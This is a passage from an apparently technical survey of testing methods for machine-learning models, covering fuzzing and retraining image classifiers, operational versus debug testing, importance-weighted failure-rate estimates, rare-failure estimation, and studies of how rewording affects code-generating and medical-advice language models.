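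None of the 18 models was on the panels that filtered the questions, so none scores low simply because the questions were selected using its own failures. The exam may still be biased against Google and Anthropic models. Three of the seven panel models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so questions that exposed weaknesses peculiar to Google's or Anthropic's models had more chances to be selected. Newer models from those two companies may have inherited some of these weaknesses. A small gap between companies on this exam is therefore weak evidence about which has the more reliable model.

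Selection also affects the comparison with people. Individual people solved 80.3% of the original questions and 90.8% of those left after filtering for human success and further quality checks. The 90.8% for a person and the 97% for a model both come from questions chosen partly by who had failed them, so neither figure measures how often people or models fail on easy questions in general.

Freezing the questions means every later model is tested on the same set, and keeping 432 of the 544 private makes it harder to train on them. But because a frozen set can't add questions for new weaknesses, it probably won't reveal when a future model fails at something that all seven panel models did perfectly.

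### Finding faults and repairing them

These searches are still useful for finding faults, which doesn't require an unbiased sample. As with a successful attack, one valid failure proves that the fault exists, however the tester found it. Random tests could easily miss a fault that appears only when thick fog is combined with motion blur, whereas a fuzzer can keep a foggy image and add blur to it later.

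Developers can then train the model on the failures. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failures found with one coverage measure and tested it on failures found with the others. Average accuracy rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, and on traffic signs it rose from 1.1% to 77.9%.

These gains probably overstate the benefit of the repair. The tests consist of the original network's own failures, so its score on them starts near zero. Another network with the same design and ordinary training, but a different random initialisation, might also score higher without any repair, and the study doesn't report such a comparison. The tests for the different coverage measures also used the same fog, rain and blur, so the results don't show that the repair extends to other kinds of change. Guo and colleagues summarise a study by Yang and colleagues, which found that retraining on failures from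 one generator did not fix the errors found with another.

The retrained networks had also seen altered versions of the images later used to evaluate them, because the fuzzer started from the test images. Ghamizi and colleagues found that, for one model retrained with the help of neuron coverage, this kind of leak raised accuracy on unaltered images from 88.0% to 95.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.4% to 62.7%.

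Repairing a model can also make it worse on ordinary inputs. The traffic sign model's accuracy on the original test set fell by at least two percentage points. Its error rate had been 0.31%, so it now makes more than seven times as many mistakes on ordinary signs. Its accuracy on the fuzzed images rose by 77 points, so it makes fewer errors overall only if images like those make up more than about 2.5% of its inputs in use. Retraining on the failures TensorFuzz found, which came from very few photographs, lowered accuracy on the original test sets by an average of 21 points.

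Simpler remedies may work as well or better. Ghamizi and colleagues started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that had 71.6% accuracy on corrupted images. Further ordinary training raised its accuracy to 78.8%, and adding PGD examples raised it to 80.3%. Training on inputs chosen by DeepGini raised it only to 72.9%, and training on inputs chosen by neuron coverage reduced it to 70.4%. They tested only the measures that choose inputs, not complete tools, so a full fuzzer might do better.

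A carmaker can check whether retraining has repaired a model by dividing its photographs into two groups before searching for failures. It can fuzz the first group and retrain the model on the failures it finds. It can then compare the old and new models on the second group, using both the unaltered photographs and copies with weather effects chosen independently of either model's failures.

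## Searching for failures while keeping track of how likely they are

A search guided by the model's responses finds failures that random tests would miss, but the number it finds doesn't show how often the model will fail in use. Tests that follow the operational profile measure that rate but find few failures. Software engineers were already arguing in the 1990s about which kind of test to spend a limited budget on.

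### Tests that follow use and tests aimed at faults

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish operational testing from debug testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. An operational tester runs inputs at the frequencies expected from users and waits for failures. A debug tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures. Most companies preferred debug testing, but the Cleanroom development method largely replaced it with operational testing. One critic said this would create false confidence.

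Earlier comparisons had asked which approach was more likely to find at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues ask how reliable the program is after developers have fixed the failures that testing found, which they call delivered reliability. They group failing inputs into failure regions, where one fix repairs everything in a region. Region $i$ has a failure rate $q_i$, the chance that an input in use falls in it, and a detection rate $d_i$, the chance that a debug test does. After $T$ tests and the resulting fixes, the expected failure probability is

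$$E=\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T$$

For operational testing, $d_i$ equals $q_i$, so with a single region, debug testing is better if its tests are more likely than ordinary use to hit that region. If a debug test costs five times as much as an operational test, it has to be about five times as likely to hit the region.

When a program has several failure regions, the better testing method can depend on the number of tests. In one of their examples, a program has one region with a failure rate of 0.1% and 19 with a rate of 0.01% each. The debug tester divides the tests equally among 20 parts of the input space, each containing one region. A test in the part with the large region hits that region 5% of the time, but a test in any other part hits its small region only 0.001% of the time.

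| Tests | Failure rate after operational testing | Failure rate after debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290% | 0.290% |
| 400 | 0.250% | 0.226% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.19% |

After 400 tests, debug testing produces the more reliable program, although it is slightly less likely to have found any failure (64% versus 69%). After that, it falls behind because it almost never hits the small regions.

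Another example shows that tests can be more likely to find failures but less likely to make a program reliable enough. A program has one region with a failure rate of 1% and five with a rate of 0.1%, and the developer wants a total failure rate of at most 1%. Six debug tests, one aimed at each region, have a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. The debug tests are 97% likely to find a failure, compared with 9% for six operational tests. But they have only a 4.1% chance of meeting the target, compared with 5.8% for the operational tests, because this requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones. *Comparing the effectiveness of testing methods in improving programs* considers the chance of meeting a reliability requirement as well as the average result.

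These calculations assume that every fix removes its region completely and creates no new failures. Retraining a neural network guarantees neither, so repairing a rare failure can do more harm than good.

### Operational adversarial examples

Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, proposed using both approaches together for conventional software. Zhao and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks. They define an operational adversarial example as an adversarial example that is relatively likely to occur in use, with no attacker involved.

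Such an input has to look natural and have a reasonable chance of occurring in use. A photograph of a 50 sign in heavy snow looks natural but is unlikely to occur in use, because the carmaker's cars aren't supposed to drive in snow.

A profile can rarely give a separate probability for every possible image. Zhao and colleagues therefore use it to choose between small regions of the input space, and use a measure of naturalness to choose between images within each region. They propose that developers estimate the profile, pick seeds, search around them, retrain the model and measure its reliability, repeating this cycle until the model meets the reliability requirement.

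### Hierarchical distribution-aware testing

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents a working three-step method for the search part of this cycle.

The first step estimates the profile from the training images. As in the cell-based method, a second neural network compresses each image, in this case to between 4 and 32 numbers. The estimated density is high where many training images are similar.

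The second step picks seeds that are both common and vulnerable. Measuring how often the model fails around every possible seed would use up the test budget, so the method instead compares the model's output for each seed with its outputs for images that have other labels, and treats a small gap as a sign of vulnerability. Across five data sets, the correlation between this gap and the measured local robustness had an average strength of 0.56 to 0.79.

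The method then ranks the seeds by density multiplied by vulnerability. A seed that scores 0.5 for density and 0.6 for vulnerability gets 0.30, so it ranks above a very common but safe seed with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and above a fragile but unusual one with scores of 0.1 and 0.9.

The third step runs an evolutionary search around each seed. It may change each pixel only by a limit $r$, chosen so that images with different correct labels are at least $2r$ apart. For MNIST the limit is 0.1, and for CIFAR-10 and the house numbers in SVHN it is 0.03. The search starts with 1,000 noisy copies of the seed. Its loss $J(x)$ is the confidence score from the earlier evolutionary search with the sign reversed, so it is positive when the model fails. The search first maximises $J$ alone. Once most candidates make the model fail, it maximises

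$$F(x)=J(x)+\alpha\,L(x)$$

where $L$ is a naturalness score and $\alpha$ is its weight. If failures stop being the majority, the search returns to $J$.

Suppose one candidate has a loss of 0.60 and a naturalness score of −0.50, while another has a loss of 0.15 and a naturalness score of −0.02. The search ranks the first higher at the start, but later, with $\alpha=1$, it ranks the second higher, by 0.13 to 0.10, accepting a weaker failure in exchange for a less visible change.

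The seed selection works as intended. The chosen seeds had 3.5 to 12 times the density of random seeds, and the model was more likely to fail near them. Seeds chosen by DeepGini, which favours images the model is unsure about, had only 15% to 55% of the density of random seeds, so choosing seeds by uncertainty tends to pick unusual inputs.

The evolutionary search was about as successful as PGD, and its changes were harder to see. On CIFAR-10, both found a failure for every chosen seed. The evolutionary search took 709 seconds, compared with 10 for PGD, but it doesn't need the model's gradients.

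### Did the repaired models become more reliable?

Huang and colleagues retrained their networks on the failures from each method. They then measured accuracy on the ordinary test set and on a new set of failures of the original networks. These are the SVHN results with 50,000 test cases:

| Source of the failures used for retraining | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on new failures |
|---|---|---|
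| No retraining | 94.9% | 0% |
| PGD | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| Coverage-guided testing | 76.4% | 56.6% |
| Images drawn from an autoencoder | 78.2% | 24.0% |
| Hierarchical method | 80.6% | 91.3% |

Among the retrained networks, the hierarchical method has the best result in both columns. But the new failures came from a search that also favoured small changes around common images, which probably gives the hierarchical method an advantage in the last column.

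Retraining looks less favourable when judged by delivered reliability, because the share of ordinary house numbers that the network misreads rose from 5.1% to 19.4%. Retraining therefore reduces total errors only if more than about 13.5% of the inputs in use resemble the new failures. With just 500 test cases, ordinary accuracy fell by one percentage point and accuracy on the new failures rose to 51.2%, so the break-even share was about 1.9%. Even 1.9% seems high for failures that a search had to construct pixel by pixel. The results for handwritten digits were much better, as ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.5 points after 50,000 test cases.

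A failure found near a common seed can also be rare. If 0.1% of the inputs in use fall in the region around a seed, and one in a million of those inputs causes a failure, that region adds one failure per billion inputs. Huang and colleagues' search can find such a failure but doesn't estimate how rare it is.

### What a naturalness score can miss

In the main experiments, the naturalness score is based on the average squared difference between the changed image and the seed, so it measures closeness to the seed, which isn't quite the same as naturalness. The thin fog described at the start brightens every pixel by 0.1, more than three times the limit for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the search could not produce it on those data sets. Yet drivers encounter thin fog far more often than a pattern of tiny pixel changes that fools the model.

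Another option is to use a second model to check whether an image looks realistic. Huang and colleagues tested a method that draws new digits directly from an autoencoder. An automatic check, also based on an autoencoder, accepted 98.5% of the failures as valid. But their average distance from the seed was 0.558, more than five times the limit, and some no longer showed the original digit, including a 7 that appeared to have become a 1.

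A second model can also reject images that it should accept. If it was trained only on photographs taken in clear weather, it may score real fog as unnatural, and the search will then avoid fog, which the carmaker needs to test. Testers can check for this by comparing the second model's scores on real photographs from every scenario.

### Weighting the failures that a search finds

Importance weighting allows testers to concentrate on suspicious inputs and still estimate the failure rate in use. It counts each failure less if the tester made that input more likely to be selected. For $n$ tests chosen with probabilities $Q(x)$, the estimate is

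$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Op(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,I\{M\text{ fails on }x_i\}$$

where $Op(x)$ is the profile and $I$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the carmaker suspects that its sign classifier struggles with low sun behind a sign, which makes up 0.1% of use. It spends 500 of 1,000 tests there and the model fails 100 of them. The other 500 tests follow the rest of the profile and produce no failures. The raw failure rate is 10%, but each failure has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, so the weighted estimate is

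$$\frac{100\times0.002}{1000}=0.02\%$$

The estimate of 0.02% is misleading on its own. The 500 tests from the other 99.9% of use found no failures, but by the $3/n$ rule, the failure rate there could still be as high as about 0.6%. The true overall rate could therefore be about 30 times the estimate. A single failure among those 500 tests would have had a weight of 1.998 and raised the estimate to 0.22%.

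The low-sun tests were useful for finding something to repair, but of little use for estimating the overall failure rate. Low sun is so rare in operation that even if the model failed every time it occurred, this would add only 0.1 percentage points to that rate. If all 1,000 tests had followed the operational profile and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.3%, but only about one test would have shown low sun.

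In principle, one search can both find failures and estimate how often they occur. If a tester knew which inputs fail and sampled only those, in proportion to the operational profile, every failure would have a weight equal to the true failure rate and the estimate would be exact. Testers don't know this in advance, so the quality of the estimate depends on how well the search predicts where the failures are.

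### Estimating accuracy from 200 labels

A company may have thousands of recorded inputs from real use but only enough money to label a few hundred. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method for choosing which inputs to label in order to find many failures and estimate the model's accuracy from the same labels.

DeepEST picks the first image at random. After that, it makes a random choice 20% of the time. In the other 80%, it favours images that seem likely to fail, either because the model has low confidence or because they are unlike the training data. If $y_j$ is 1 when the model gets image $j$ wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the error rate after choosing image $i$ at step $k$ is

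$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in s_k}y_j+\frac{y_i}{q_{k,i}}\Bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded images, $s_k$ is the set already labelled, and $q_{k,i}$ is the probability of choosing image $i$ at step $k$. The final estimate is the average over all steps. If DeepEST was 50 times more likely than a random draw to choose a particular failure, that failure counts for about a fiftieth as much.

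Guerriero and colleagues tested it on five networks, with 200 labels per run and 30 runs each. In the last two columns, a value above 1 means a more precise estimate than random sampling gave:

| Network and data | Failures found at random | Failures found by confidence | Failures found by combined guide | Relative precision, confidence | Relative precision, combined guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
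| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

On all five networks, the version guided by confidence found the most failures but estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling. On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, its relative precision of 0.14 means that about 28 random labels would have given an equally good estimate. The version guided by both confidence and distance from the training data found about two to nine times as many failures as random sampling and estimated accuracy more precisely on three networks. With only 30 runs, ratios between roughly 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance, but most of the larger differences probably aren't.

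DeepEST can therefore combine the strengths of both approaches, but only when its guide predicts failures well. Images that the model gets wrong with high confidence cause the most trouble. DeepEST usually selects such an image only through the 20% of its choices that are random, so the failure counts as much as up to about five ordinary ones. In a run of 200 tests, one such failure can raise the estimated error rate by as much as 2.5 percentage points, while the true error rate of ConvNet5 on MNIST is only 0.95%.

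### Failures too rare to find by random sampling

Some failures are so rare that even millions of random changes to a seed may not produce one. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability of such failures with adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very unlikely event with a series of more likely ones.

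For a photograph of a 50 sign, the method could work as follows:

1. Make 10,000 copies with random noise and measure the lead of "50" over the next label in each.
2. Keep the 1,000 copies with the smallest lead, and record the largest lead among them as the new limit.
3. Duplicate these copies at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the lead above the limit or the noise outside its allowed range.
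5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the copies make the model fail.

The failure probability is the product of the shares kept in each round:

$$P(\text{failure})=P_1\times P_2\times\cdots\times P_K$$

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the copies and 30% of the next set fail, the probability of failure is $0.1^6\times0.3$, or three in ten million.

Splitting is most useful for extremely rare failures. Webb and colleagues used 1,000 steps per copy in their first experiment, so each round required ten million runs of the model. Six rounds would take 60 million runs, and random sampling would find about 18 failures in this example with the same number. If the failure probability were $10^{-20}$, splitting would need about 200 million runs, while random sampling would need more than $10^{20}$.

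One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Random sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed failures for eight of them. Splitting also agreed with random sampling on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

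Zhao lists later estimators of this kind, including one from 2023 that uses the model's gradients to guide the random steps. Webb and colleagues' estimate covers one seed and one noise distribution, so testers still have to average over many seeds according to the profile to estimate the failure rate in use.

Splitting can also miss a failure region completely. It works best when the lead shrinks gradually on the way to a failure. Suppose a pattern of pixels makes the model answer "80", but half of the pattern has no effect on the lead. The method then can't guide the copies towards the full pattern, and most will collect wherever the lead is lower. If the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the method stops and reports zero. Webb and colleagues warn that it may miss failures whose probability is below this minimum, and that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than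 the probability of failure when there is a capable attacker.

### Rare failures in language models

Rare failures also matter for language models, because even a very rare failure will occur often if millions of people use the model. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) studies models that classify text, for example as positive or negative. Its method, RoMA, makes up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by swapping words for similar ones and records the model's confidence in the runner-up label for each version. It checks whether these values follow a bell curve and transforms them if they don't. It then uses the curve to calculate how often the model's label would change.

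This can give an estimate even if none of the 1,000 versions changes the answer. Suppose there are two labels, and the runner-up's confidence averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06. To change the answer, it would have to reach 0.50, which is five standard deviations above the average. If confidence follows a bell curve, that happens about three times in ten million. But the highest of 1,000 values is usually only a little over three standard deviations above the average, so we can't tell from the sample whether the curve is accurate at five. The true probability could be many times higher.

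Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with an exact calculation on small networks and found errors of no more than 1%. That is accurate enough to compare models that fail fairly often, but it doesn't validate an estimated failure rate of three in ten million.

When a model writes replies, testers may want to know the probability of a particular rare one. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so testers can multiply the probabilities of those that make up a reply to get the probability of that exact reply. If a reply has 20 words and each has a probability of 0.5, its probability is about one in a million.

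Estimating the probability of a whole category, such as all replies that reveal a password, is harder because there are too many possible wordings to list. Testers could alter the model to produce such replies more often, then correct for the change with importance weights. If the altered model doubles the probability of each of the 20 words in a reply, that reply gets a weight of about one in a million. But if it makes five words in another reply ten times less likely and leaves the others unchanged, that reply gets a weight of 100,000 and could determine the whole estimate. Levy and colleagues mention this sensitivity to a few heavily weighted samples as a weakness of importance sampling.

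### A wrong profile and regions that nobody tests

If the profile is wrong, the weighted estimate is too, but the carmaker can often correct the estimate by reweighting its old results. If low sun makes up 5% of use instead of 0.1%, low-sun failures add one percentage point to the overall failure rate instead of 0.02.

A wrong profile does more lasting damage when it determines which seeds to search. If most training photographs come from cities, the hierarchical method will give signs on country roads a low density and may never search around them. Correcting the profile later won't reveal failures around seeds that were never searched. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the inputs in use will resemble the training data. DeepEST uses recorded inputs from real use instead, which is safer as long as the recordings are recent.

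Importance weighting also requires that every input that can occur in use has some chance of being selected for testing. If the carmaker never tests signs in tunnels, neither the estimate nor its calculated uncertainty will reflect failures there, so both can look good even if the model fails in every tunnel.

Mixing in random tests protects against this, but how well depends on their number. DeepEST makes about 40 of its 200 choices at random. If none of those 40 fails, the guided choices could still be missing failures on up to about 7% of inputs. With 200 random tests and no failures, that bound would fall to 1.5%. The carmaker can therefore first decide how large an overlooked failure rate it could accept. If that rate is 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 random tests without a failure, and can use the rest of its budget for the search.

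## Measuring how far a coding task can be reworded before a language model fails

A developer who wants a program that changes one letter in a text to another might ask a language model to "replace", "swap" or "substitute" the letter, and the choice of word may affect the program the model writes. Paul and colleagues measure this effect with a method called scenario domain analysis. As in research on attacks, they examine how far an input has to change before the model fails, but they consider only changes that a well-meaning user might make.

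### Two distances

The method starts from the minimal distance to failure, $\Delta_{D^s}(t,M)$, the micro measure for ordinary use defined earlier. This is the distance from a seed $t$ to the nearest input in the scenario on which the model $M$ fails. Text needs a second measure as well. An input is safe if the model succeeds on it and on everything nearer to the seed, and the maximal safe distance is the distance to the furthest safe input:

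$$\nabla_{D^s}(t,M)=\max_{x\in D^s}\{\|x,t\| : x \text{ is safe}\}$$

Suppose the seed is "Count the vowels in a word" and the scenario contains only four other wordings:

| Wording | Distance from seed | Does the program behave as before? |
|---|---|---|
| Tally the vowels in a word | 0.1 | Yes |
| Count the vowels in a term | 0.2 | Yes |
| Total the vowels in a word | 0.5 | No |
| Number the vowels in a term | 0.7 | Yes |

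The maximal safe distance is 0.2 and the minimal distance to failure is 0.5. The last wording doesn't count as safe, even though the model handles it, because the model fails on a wording closer to the original.

For images, the safe distance and the distance to failure are practically the same, because a tester can thicken artificial fog in tiny steps. If the model first fails at a thickness of 0.5, it still succeeds at 0.499. For text, the distances can differ, because there may be no meaningful sentence to try between two wordings. Paul and colleagues prove that the safe distance never exceeds the distance to failure and that no input in the scenario lies strictly between them. The distances can still be equal for text, as when two wordings both lie at 0.5 and the model first fails there on only one of them. The other wording still counts as safe, so both distances are 0.5.

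### Working outwards from the seed

For each programming task, the method works as follows:

1. Look up the five nearest neighbours of each word in the description. These come from GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers based on how often they occur together.
2. Make paraphrases by replacing up to five words with their neighbours.
3. Sort the paraphrases by their distance from the original description.
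4. Ask the model for a program from the original description, then from each paraphrase, starting with the nearest.
5. Use EvoSuite, an automatic test writer, to write tests for the original program and the new one. The model fails if the two programs give different outputs on any of these tests.
6. Stop at the first failure, and record its distance and that of the last success.
7. If no paraphrase causes a failure, allow one more neighbour per word and one more replacement, and continue with the new paraphrases.

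Averaging over the set $T$ of tasks gives two scores:

$$R^o=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\|t,FF(t)\|,\qquad R^*=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\|t,LS(t)\|$$

Here $FF(t)$ is the first failing paraphrase and $LS(t)$ is the last successful one.

Paul and colleagues prove that $R^o$ accurately estimates the true distance to failure if the list contains every wording in the scenario up to the first failure. Their lists were probably far from complete. The descriptions averaged about 20 words. Replacing two of 20 words, with five choices for each, gives 4,750 paraphrases, but the lists contained only 236 on average. The model might have failed on a closer paraphrase that was missing from the list, so $R^o$ can overstate the distance but not understate it, much as a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy.

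They also take the small gap between $R^o$ and $R^*$, about 5% on average, as evidence that the scores are accurate. But if the list is missing a nearer failure, both scores may be too large even though the gap between them is small.

### What depends on the model under test

The first three steps don't use the model being tested, so every model gets the same paraphrases in the same order. In their earlier version, Paul and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison between models fair.

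Stopping and judging depend on the model. Stopping early does not harm the score, because the method measures the stopping point. But a single failure decides the task's result, even if the model would have succeeded on the next 50 paraphrases.

The judging is a bigger problem, because the standard is the model's own first program, which may be wrong. As with the road signs, such an oracle can miss an error that the model repeats, or count a correction as a failure. An earlier study of Codex by Zhuo and colleagues, mentioned by Paul and colleagues, avoided this by counting only tasks the model had solved in their original wording.

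Two correct programs can also behave differently in cases the description doesn't cover. For example, if the task is to replace one character with another and the text is missing, one program might return nothing and another might report an error. EvoSuite may well test that case.

When discussing the experiment's weaknesses, Paul and colleagues describe a comparison with a "reference program", which could mean the benchmark's own solution. Using that solution would remove some of these problems, but their formal definition uses the model's first program.

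### Results on 900 Java tasks

Nine hundred tasks were drawn at random from ScenEval, 600 from textbooks and 300 from real programming questions. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025), which also uses ScenEval, describes the benchmark as having more than 12,000 Java tasks, each with a reference solution and labels for topic and complexity.

The four models were Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 (13B) and Falcon 7B. The researchers repeated the test with ten measures of distance. Some count shared words or edits, and others compare lists of numbers that represent the sentences. One, called RoBERTa after the language model behind it, scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. These are some of the averages at the first failure:

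| Model | Runs needed, sorted by RoBERTa | Words replaced, sorted by RoBERTa | Words replaced, sorted by word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 14.8 | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Codex | 14.1 | 2.03 | 1.42 |
| Llama 2 | 13.6 | 2.43 | 1.09 |
| Falcon | 13.8 | 2.03 | 1.14 |

The average was below 17 runs per task for every model and distance measure. BASFuzz, a recent tool that searches for failures in language software, needs 148 to 286.

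The method is slow even though it needs few runs per task. Each run takes about 350 seconds, including about 18 to get a program from the model and the rest to write and run the tests. At 14 runs per task, 900 tasks would take one computer about 51 days for each model and distance measure. Paul and colleagues suggest using several computers in parallel.

They conclude that a model starts to write incorrect programs when a user replaces two or three words with close neighbours, and that it will probably cope with smaller changes. The last column of the table contradicts the second claim. When the paraphrases with the fewest replacements came first, the models failed after an average of 1.1 to 1.4 replacements. Since every paraphrase replaces at least one word, an average of 1.09 means that Llama 2 failed after a single replacement on at least 91% of the tasks, and Gemini Pro did so on at least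 67%. The figure of two or three words comes from ordering the paraphrases by the other measures, so it is not the smallest change that causes a failure.

### Changed wording or changed task?

In some of these failures, the model may have correctly understood a prompt whose meaning had changed. One of the published paraphrases is "Write a Java program to replace a specified protagonist while another character". GloVe places "protagonist" near "character" because both words occur in writing about stories, but a Java program that replaces characters has nothing to do with protagonists. The second-nearest neighbour of "write" is "read", and substituting it would also change the task.

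Paul and colleagues deliberately keep such paraphrases because people make mistakes in wording and a good coding tool should cope with them. That is a fair reason to include a slip such as "a applicable character", but it's much harder to imagine a developer typing "Notes a Java program to replace same depending character", another of the examples.

Liguori and colleagues used stricter rules for replacing words, according to Paul and colleagues. They accepted a synonym only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and had a similarity score of at least 0.85. The part-of-speech rule would reject replacing "to" with "would", but that rule alone would allow replacing "character" with "protagonist", since both are nouns. People could check a sample of the paraphrases on which the model failed to see how many still describe the original task.

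### Changed wording or chance?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one description can produce different programs on different runs. Paul and colleagues don't mention using a setting that reduces this randomness or running the same description more than once. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* also used one program per model and task, on the grounds that developers often use the first answer they get. Using one program is reasonable for judging the quality of typical code, but it can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

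Chance could explain much of this result. If wording had no effect, but one run in 14 produced a program that behaved differently in some test, the search would still reach its first failure after 14 paraphrases on average, which is about the number observed in the experiment.

Comparing sorting orders gives a rough check on whether failures came from drifting too far from the original meaning. If they did, sorting by closeness in meaning should delay them. But the search took about as long whichever measure set the order. For Gemini Pro, the averages ranged from 14.5 to 16.6 runs, with margins of error of almost two, and sorting by the number of changed letters gave the highest average. This suggests that failures were scattered through the lists, either by chance or because unsuitable words appeared throughout.

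A simple control would be to give each model the original description 20 times and count how often the program's behaviour changes. If it changed on 7% of these runs, the paraphrases would have added almost nothing to the normal variation between runs.

The number of runs is more useful for estimating how often a rewording causes failure, which the distance to the nearest failure wouldn't measure even with that control. One failure in about 14 runs means roughly 7% of the tested paraphrases failed, whatever the cause. This pooled figure gives more weight to tasks with long searches, so the average failure rate per task is probably higher.

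### Which model came out best?

Gemini Pro had the best average score on nine of the ten distance measures, and Codex had the best on the other. After correcting for multiple testing, Paul and colleagues found significant differences in 12 of the 60 comparisons, eight of them between Codex and Falcon. Gemini Pro differed significantly from all three other models on the RoBERTa measure, and only from Llama 2 on one other measure. On the remaining eight measures, it did not differ significantly from any model.

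The differences between models also vary in size between the average scores and the significance tests. Under Euclidean distance, Codex leads Falcon by 0.104 in the average scores but by only 0.004 in the significance test. The tests include only tasks with valid scores for both models. The paper doesn't report how many tasks this excludes, but the excluded set would have to be very unusual to explain the discrepancy.

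Even more strangely, when the measure is the number of word edits, the test finds a difference of exactly zero between Codex and Falcon, and the results of comparing each with Gemini Pro match to six decimal places. Two such different models might have failed on the same paraphrases because those paraphrases changed the task, or there may be an error in the data. Either way, the ranking needs to be checked before anyone relies on it.

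The earlier version of the work recommends RoBERTa because it gave every paraphrase of a task a different distance. The next best measure, ChrF, did so for 93% of paraphrases, and Euclidean distance for 74%. But a random number generator would also give every paraphrase a different number. A good distance measure has to order the paraphrases correctly, and comparing its order with people's judgements would test that better.

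### Harder tasks and advanced topics

All four models failed after less rewording on more complex tasks. Paul and colleagues measured complexity by the number of independent routes through the reference solution, from one to six, and averaged the scores at each level. Under Euclidean distance, the correlation between complexity and robustness was about −0.98 for every model. Under the other measures, the strength of the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Each correlation is based on only six averages, which hide the variation between individual tasks.

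The models were also less robust on multi-threading, regular expressions and data structures than on arrays and strings. These findings are plausible, but they don't show that wording matters more for difficult tasks, because a complex program has more behaviour that can change between runs even if the description stays the same. For example, the output of a multi-threaded program can vary with timing, so the oracle may record a failure when it compares two identical programs.

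There is some evidence that the failures usually mean the code really got worse. On average, the program from the first failing paraphrase was structurally further from the reference solution than the one before it. In some cases it was closer, so the model may have corrected an earlier mistake.

All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and today's coding models are much stronger. Paul and colleagues leave newer models to future research, so their figure of two or three words is weak evidence about current tools. Evidence from other tasks suggests the newest models are still not fully consistent. On Humanity's First Exam, for example, even the best models did worse when they had to answer repeatedly and on close variants. But that test doesn't separate the effect of wording from chance either, and it contains no programming tasks like these.

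### Patients' messages and doctors' judgements

Medical researchers have found a better way to check whether a rewording changes the right answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied how non-clinical details in patients' messages affect language models' advice. MIT News reports that typing errors, extra white space and colourful language can make a model's treatment recommendations less accurate.

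A later study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians. Each case had up to four rewritten versions, which swapped or removed the patient's gender or made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. The physicians and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. Three physicians judged each original case, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

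On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the physicians at 90.5%. Rewriting the cases in a colourful tone lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points under every kind of rewriting.

A rewritten message might contain new medical information, just as "protagonist" changes a coding task. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewriting. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

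| | Manage at home | In-person visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians' stability largely results from how the researchers chose these cases, so comparing the physicians with the models isn't fair. The models' losses are still informative, because there is good reason to think the correct decision didn't change in these cases. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that an unchanged decision doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. GPT-4o wrote the altered messages, so real patients may express themselves differently.

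This test avoids two other weaknesses of the coding experiment. It judges each model against the physicians' answers instead of the model's own answers, and it takes the majority of three runs, which reduces the effect of chance. Comparing each model only with itself would have made MedGemma look better than it was, because its answers changed little when the wording changed, even though it had the lowest accuracy on the original cases.

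### Agents with reworded instructions

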